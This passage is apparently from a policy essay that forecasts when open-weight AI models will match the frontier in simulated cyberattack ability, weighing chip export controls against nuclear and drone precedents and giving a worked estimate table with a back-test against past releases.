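Advanced chips look more like nuclear material than like drones, because few companies can make them and large data centres are hard to hide. But a bomb needs a minimum amount of uranium or plutonium, while the compute needed for a given AI capability shrinks every year. Chips also have millions of lawful customers, which makes inspection harder and refusing sales more expensive. Controls on chips can probably delay the spread of a capability by months or a few years. The nuclear record gives little reason to expect them to hold for decades without a treaty and without alliances that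 reduce demand.

### A forecast from start to finish

A forecaster could ask when anyone will be able to download a model that can carry out a complete cyberattack on a simulated company network as well as the best closed model on sale in early December 2026. AISI's tests could settle the answer.

Four developers (Z.ai, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Amazon) have published models that were within about eight months of the frontier in 2026, and one such release is enough to spread a capability. But three of the four are Chinese and exposed to the chip rule, and Z.ai and Moonshot have already reported or expect delays, so the supply is less secure than one might expect with four developers.

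A forecast of how a dual-use AI capability will spread should use a reference case that spreads in the same way. Nuclear weapons don't fit because nobody sells or publishes them. Armed drones are a better match for how sellers behave, but they spread too slowly. Earlier open-weight models are the closest case. Their lag in hacking ability was six to ten months for most of 2025 and four to seven months in 2026, so six months is a fair starting point.

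The forecast should account for the chip rule and the safeguards against distillation. If they delay the main Chinese releases by six months, and there is a one-in-three chance that no other developer fills the gap, they add an average of two months to the forecast.

| Estimate | Calculation | Lag | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Shortest lag measured in 2026 | 4 months | April 2027 |
| Central | Usual lag plus the expected delay | 8 months | August 2027 |
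| Late | Longest lag of 2025 plus a full six-month slip | 16 months | April 2028 |

As a matter of judgement, the range has about an 80% chance of containing the true date.

The method can be checked against Claude Mythos Preview. In April 2026, a forecaster using AISI's lags from 2025 would have expected an open-weight equivalent between October 2026 and February 2027. Fasano and colleagues' tests suggest that GLM-5.3 was the equivalent, in which case it arrived in August, two months before the range began. Barry's index puts GLM-5.3 at the level of closed models from early 2026, before Mythos Preview. On that measure, the equivalent came later, perhaps in November with Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched the newer Claude Mythos 5 in AISI's tests, and the forecast would have been right. The possibility that an equivalent arrived in August is a reason to keep the early estimate at four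 months.

Two developments would change the range most. If Chinese developers stop publishing weights or lose all their overseas computing power, the late estimate becomes the better guide. If Amazon or another developer with secure access to chips publishes a model close to the frontier, the chip rule will hardly matter for this capability, and the early estimate becomes more likely to be right.
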